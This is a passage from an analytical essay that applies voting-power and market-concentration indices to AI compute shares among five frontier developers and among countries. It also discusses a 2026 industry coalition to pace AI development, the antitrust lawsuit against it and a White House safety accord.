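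The best argument for a threshold of half is that a coalition above it has more compute than all its rivals combined. If both sides pooled their chips and used them equally well, the coalition could train the larger model. These are demanding conditions, and a single developer with better methods might beat a coalition that has more chips.

Other purposes imply very different quotas. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so any of the five companies could manage one alone. If the quota is below 10% of the five companies' combined compute, each company wins by itself and has 20% of Banzhaf power. An agreement to slow down would need all five, since any company that stayed out could carry on. If the quota is above 90%, the only winning coalition contains all five, and each again has 20% of the power. SpaceXAI's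 refusal would then matter as much as that of OpenAI, which has nearly three times the compute.

An analyst should therefore first decide what the coalition must be able to do, then calculate and report the result for more than one quota.

### Small errors and large jumps

Power indices change in jumps because a coalition either passes the quota or doesn't. The table shows Banzhaf power at a quota of half for four sets of figures. The last two rows reflect the lease of Colossus 1, which moved compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. They use Epoch AI's later and earlier estimates of the site's size, respectively.

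| Compute figures | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 medians | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 2,219 |
| DeepMind at the low end of its interval | 28.6% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 2,219 |
| Lease of 280,000 H100e | 38.5% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 2,347 |
| Lease of 300,000 H100e | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 2,359 |

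If DeepMind's compute is at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, OpenAI and Anthropic become the winning pair. DeepMind and Anthropic then swap places in the power index, but the HHI does not change.

The balance of power also depends on the size of the lease. If it covers 300,000 H100e, any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together hold more than half of the five developers' compute, and no coalition without two of them does. Meta is then in Luxembourg's position, with 16.3% of the compute but no power. If the lease covers 280,000, DeepMind and Anthropic together fall just short of half, so Meta and SpaceXAI regain some influence and OpenAI becomes the most powerful company, although its own compute has not changed. The two estimates differ by only 0.3% of the five developers' compute, far less than the error in any of the figures.

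Some of these jumps reflect a real feature of majorities, but nobody knows the amounts of compute precisely enough to say whether a given pair has a majority. The Monte Carlo method described earlier would help if the analyst calculated the power index in every draw and reported the average and the range. The Nakamoto coefficient also jumps, though less often, and it is two in all four rows.

### Treating every coalition as equally likely

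The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each company tosses a coin to decide whether to join. On that assumption, with the December medians and a quota of half, OpenAI would be decisive half the time and SpaceXAI a quarter of the time.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), used American and European elections to test the assumption that people vote as if by tossing coins. Under that assumption, the chance that one vote decides an election is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In real elections, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the coin-toss model exaggerated the power of voters in large electorates. This undermines the conclusion of Banzhaf's *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) that the US Electoral College favours voters in big states. The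 result shows that the assumption can fail badly, although it doesn't carry over directly from electorates to five companies.

Ruling out one partnership can change the ranking. Suppose OpenAI and SpaceXAI would never join the same coalition. This is conceivable because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, has sued OpenAI. Nine of the 16 winning coalitions remain. DeepMind then has seven of the 19 swings (36.8%) and OpenAI has four (21.1%), although OpenAI has more compute.

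Contracts, however, can make some coalitions more likely. Anthropic rents chips from both Google and SpaceX, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic, so these companies already have reasons to cooperate. An analyst could give such coalitions more weight, but would have to guess how much.

Supporters reply that the indices evaluate voting rules and don't predict alliances. This is a good defence for designing a legislature that will outlast its first members, which is the case Shapley and Shubik had in mind. It is weaker for compute, where there are no voting rules to design and the analyst wants to know which alliances are likely.

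### The coalition of September 2026

A real attempt at a coalition began on 12 September 2026 with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all publicly agreed the same day, despite Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

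The four companies had 83.7% of the five developers' compute in December 2025. At a quota of half, no member of their coalition is critical, because any three of them would still have a majority. The coalition therefore doesn't count toward any developer's Banzhaf score, although it came closer to forming than any other.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that customers get less for their subscriptions when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to a July statement by employees of several laboratories, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs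 accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. But the suit shows that the legal risk depends on what a coalition does. A power index would treat renting a rival's data center the same as agreeing with that rival to train more slowly, though the first is ordinary business and the second may be illegal.

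Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption.

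Critics outside government were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the leader's position, so a coalition formed for safety might also increase its members' market power.

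Lawyers disagree about how much joint work antitrust law prevents. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Joint work on testing and security therefore looks fairly safe legally, but a shared limit on the pace of development looks much less safe.

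The government itself then brought the companies together. On 29 September, the five developers' companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

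Getting all five to accept audits was easier than getting any of them to accept a joint speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation to govern the pace and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic took that step alone, which the subscribers' lawsuit would allow.

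## Measuring whether one holder dominates

Two markets can have the same Herfindahl index (HHI) even if one has a clear leader and the other does not. Suppose Market C has four holders with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and Market D has four with 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Both have an HHI of 3,400, but the top two holders in Market C are tied, while the leader in Market D is 30 percentage points ahead of its closest rivals. The HHIs match because the larger shares of Market D's first and third holders add 900 and 300 points, which offset the 1,200 points lost from the smaller share of its second holder.

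The HHI can fall even as the largest holder's lead grows. If the shares in Market C changed to 48%, 20%, 20% and 12%, the HHI would drop to 3,248 while the gap between the largest and second-largest holders grew from zero to 28 percentage points.

Researchers have proposed several measures that might do better. Three come from the economics of competition and one from the study of war.

### Kwoka's squared gaps

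In 1977 John Kwoka, an economist at the FTC, proposed an index of how unequal neighbouring companies are. It ranks the holders by size, then squares the gap between each one and the next. With $p_i$ as the $i$th-largest share, written as a fraction:

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (p_i - p_{i+1})^2$$

The gaps between the successive shares of the five frontier developers are 2.6, 6.4, 3.2 and 6.2 percentage points, and squaring and adding them gives just under 0.01. However, *Market concentration and market stability measures* (Lis-Gutiérrez, 2013), a survey for Colombia's competition authority, gives the index a value of 1 for a monopoly. A monopolist has no smaller rival, so the index can equal 1 only if it also counts the gap between the smallest holder and zero. Including that gap adds the square of the share held by SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, and raises the result to about 0.02.

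With the extra gap, five equal developers would score 0.04, twice the real developers' score, even though none of them would be ahead. Without it, they would score zero, which makes more sense for a measure of dominance.

### García Alba's dominance index

Every merger raises the HHI, even one that helps two small companies compete with a much larger one. In *A Size Dominance Index for Market Structure Analysis*, García Alba Iduñate (1994), a member of Mexico's competition commission, proposed an index intended to avoid this. The commission later used it to review mergers.

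The first step is to work out what fraction of the HHI each holder contributes. Squaring and adding those fractions gives a Herfindahl index of the contributions to the Herfindahl index:

$$P = 10{,}000 \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{s_i^2}{HHI}\right)^2$$

OpenAI contributes 36.5% of the five-developer HHI, Google DeepMind 30.1%, Anthropic 17.0%, Meta 11.9% and SpaceXAI 4.5%. The dominance index is the sum of the squares of these percentages, about 2,690. It equals the HHI when all holders are the same size and is higher otherwise.

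García Alba Iduñate suggested looking more closely at any merger that leaves the index above 2,500, the value for four equal companies. For a company accused of abusing its position, the paper suggests comparing the company's contribution to the HHI with the index. OpenAI's and DeepMind's contributions are both above the index value of 26.9%, so by this test there are two strong companies and no single dominant one.

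### A threshold for the leader

Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka (2008), in *Assessing market dominance*, designed a measure for deciding whether an individual company has a dominant position, and applied it to well-known competition cases. It produces a threshold for the leader's percentage share, which depends on the two largest holders:

$$T = 50 \times \left[1 - \gamma\,(p_1^2 - p_2^2)\right]$$

If the two largest holders have equal shares, the threshold for dominance is half the market. A bigger lead for the largest holder lowers the threshold. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the lead lowers it, and an analyst should set $\gamma$ lower where competition is intense or entry is easy.

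With $\gamma$ set to one, as in the spreadsheet that accompanies Lis-Gutiérrez's survey, the dominance threshold for the five developers is about 49%. OpenAI's share is 28.4%. OpenAI would count as dominant only if $\gamma$ were about 30 or higher, so a modest disagreement about barriers to entry would not change the result.

### An index for great powers

Ray and Singer (1973), in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, wanted to compare how unevenly the major powers shared military and industrial capability between 1816 and 1965. The number of major powers varied from five to eight over that period, which is a problem for the HHI because its lowest possible value is 2,000 with five countries and 1,250 with eight.

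Their solution was to divide the standard deviation of the shares by the largest standard deviation possible with the same number of countries. The result is 0 when all are equal and 1 when one country has everything. With $H$ as the HHI on the 0 to 1 scale, it simplifies to:

$$CON = \sqrt{\frac{H - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

For the five developers this is $\sqrt{(0.2219 - 0.2)/0.8}$, or about 0.17.

The formula uses only the HHI and the number of holders, so it can't distinguish Market C from Market D. It is also very sensitive to who counts as a member. Adding ten start-ups with almost no compute to the five developers would barely change the HHI but would raise the Ray–Singer index from 0.17 to 0.41. Ray and Singer intended this, because a smaller fraction of the members would then hold the same capability. For AI, an analyst could make concentration appear to surge by listing more minor companies.

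### Markets, developers and countries

The table calculates Kwoka's index without the gap between the smallest share and zero. The country figures use shares of AI compute of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, and their ranges depend on how other countries divide the remaining 18%.

| Measure | Market C | Market D | Five developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 3,400 | 3,400 | 2,219 | 5,284–5,448 |
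| Kwoka | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.38–0.39 |
| García Alba | 4,450 | 5,690 | 2,690 | 9,060–9,630 |
| Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold | 50% | 39.5% | 49% | 25% |
| Leader's share | 40% | 50% | 28.4% | 72% |
| Ray–Singer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.63–0.73 |

Only two of the four measures clearly distinguish Market D from Market C. García Alba's index is more than a quarter higher in Market D, and the leader passes the Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold in Market D but not in Market C. Kwoka's index hardly changes because it gives the same weight to a gap anywhere in the ranking, and Market C also has a 30-point gap, between the second and third holders.

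Among countries, all the measures indicate that the United States dominates. García Alba's index is close to its value for a monopoly, and the United States would count as dominant under the Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka test even with $\gamma$ at zero, when the threshold is 50%. The result was similar in May 2025, when Epoch AI put the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three quarters and China's at 15%, for a García Alba index of around 9,000. But a dominance measure isn't needed to see that 72% is far ahead of 10%. Such measures are more useful where the leader has between about a quarter and a half of the total.

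### When two smaller rivals merge

Suppose a company with 60% of a market has two rivals with 20% each, and the rivals merge. The HHI rises from 4,400 to 5,200. García Alba's index falls from 6,860 to 5,740, because the leader's contribution to the HHI drops from 82% to 69%. Whenever one company has more than half of a market, any merger among the others lowers García Alba's index. The index always rises when the largest company buys a rival.

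None of the five developers has more than half of their combined compute, so the effect of a merger on García Alba's index depends on which developers merge. The table compares two hypothetical mergers.

| Measure | Before | Meta and SpaceXAI | Anthropic and SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 28.4% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| HHI | 2,219 | 2,545 | 2,609 |
| García Alba | 2,690 | 2,660 | 2,830 |
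| Kwoka, without the gap to zero | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Kwoka, with the gap to zero | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold | 49.3% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| Ray–Singer | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If Meta and SpaceXAI merged, they would have 26.3%, enough to overtake DeepMind but not OpenAI, and García Alba Iduñate's index would fall slightly. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, they would become the new leader and the index would rise. The index would still be above 2,500 in both cases, so both mergers would get a detailed review under García Alba Iduñate's procedure.

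Kwoka's index more than halves or more than doubles after the Meta merger, depending on how the analyst treats the gap between the smallest company's share and zero. An analyst who didn't state this convention could report either result. The Ray–Singer index falls after both mergers, even the one that creates a larger leader, because the four remaining companies have more equal shares than the original five did.

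The same arithmetic applies to countries. If every country except the United States pooled its chips, the HHI would rise to 5,968, suggesting greater concentration. But García Alba's index would fall to about 7,720, because the United States would face one bloc with a 28% share instead of separate, smaller rivals.

Whether the lower figure reflects an improvement depends on what the stronger rival does. Mexico's commission argued in its 1993–94 annual report, when discussing mobile telephones, that two companies could be better than one with more than half the market and many tiny competitors, since a larger rival can resist the leader's attempts to drive it out. García Alba Iduñate also cites economic models in which mergers between small companies raise total welfare. But that total includes the companies' profits, so customers can be worse off even when it rises. A rival strong enough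 to fight the leader is also a more useful partner in restricting supply, because two companies that together hold a whole market need only each other's agreement to do so.

### Evidence from prices

Kwoka's own research gives some reason to worry about strong runners-up. In *The Effect of Market Shares and Share Distribution on Industry Performance*, Kwoka (1977) estimated the shares of the ten largest companies in each of 314 American manufacturing industries and compared them with price-cost margins, the share of revenue left after materials and labour. He tested the market shares themselves, not the squared gaps.

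Margins averaged about 23% in industries with no large leaders and nearly 32% where the largest company had at least 26% of the market and the second had at least 15%. A large second company apparently behaved more like the leader's partner than its opponent. But margins were 13 to 15 percentage points lower where the third company had at least 16%. Companies below third place made no clear difference to margins.

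These results don't fit the dominance measures well. Market C has two large companies and a small third one, so it matches the industries with the highest margins. Market D has a third company with 20%, which should push margins down, yet D is worse by both García Alba's index and the Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold. The five developers also pass all three of Kwoka's cut-offs, with 28.4%, 25.8% and 19.4%, which would suggest rivalry rather than dominance.

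That conclusion would rest on very little data, because only five industries had such a large third company, including tire cord and cathode-ray tubes. Kwoka also chose the cut-offs by trying many values and keeping those that fitted best, so they would probably fit new data less well.

A later Dutch study offers modest support for measuring dominance separately. *Firm-Size Distribution and Price-Cost Margins in Dutch Manufacturing* (Prince and Thurik, 1993) followed 66 industries from 1974 to 1986. It called an industry dominated if one company had more than 40% of its employees or two together had more than 50%. Margins in the 13 dominated industries were about 2 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the CR4, foreign trade and other factors. But the study grouped industries with one dominant company together with those that had two, so its result doesn't show which matters more.

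### Evidence from wars

The Ray–Singer index has the longest record of use outside economics because scholars of international relations wanted to know whether concentrated capability makes war more or less likely. Balance-of-power theorists expect more war, because a dominant state would threaten the others, while preponderance theorists expect less, because weaker states would avoid fights they would lose.

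The first major test partly supported each side. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that greater concentration was associated with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

Twenty years later, Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found an inverted U, with wars most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration. A rise in the index could therefore mean more danger or less, depending on where it started. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, much as the HHI can be split into the number of holders and the inequality of their shares. Both affected war, but the effect of each depended on the level of the other, which can't be seen from a single index of concentration.

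Powell (1996) offers a reason to expect no simple relationship. In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the difference between what each state has and what it expects to win by fighting. A very strong state that already gets most of what it wants has little to fight for, while a state that has grown quickly but still has a small share of the benefits may be dangerous even if it isn't dominant. For compute, the holders to watch would be those whose influence over AI policy is far out of line with their resources, and none of the four measures can be used to identify them.

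*Power, Parity, and Place*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports that there is still no consensus on whether equality or preponderance of power is more likely to trigger disputes. Part of the difficulty is that power is hard to measure. Kitchen warns in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026) that power has too many dimensions for composite indices to capture easily, and a share of AI chips covers only one of them.

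Shares of capability are also poor predictors of who wins. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of two states' military capabilities was barely better than random guessing at predicting how their disputes would end. They used machine learning to build a far better predictor from the same data, so the capability figures contained useful information that the ratio missed. But they trained their model on the outcomes of many past disputes, and no comparable record exists for struggles over control of AI.
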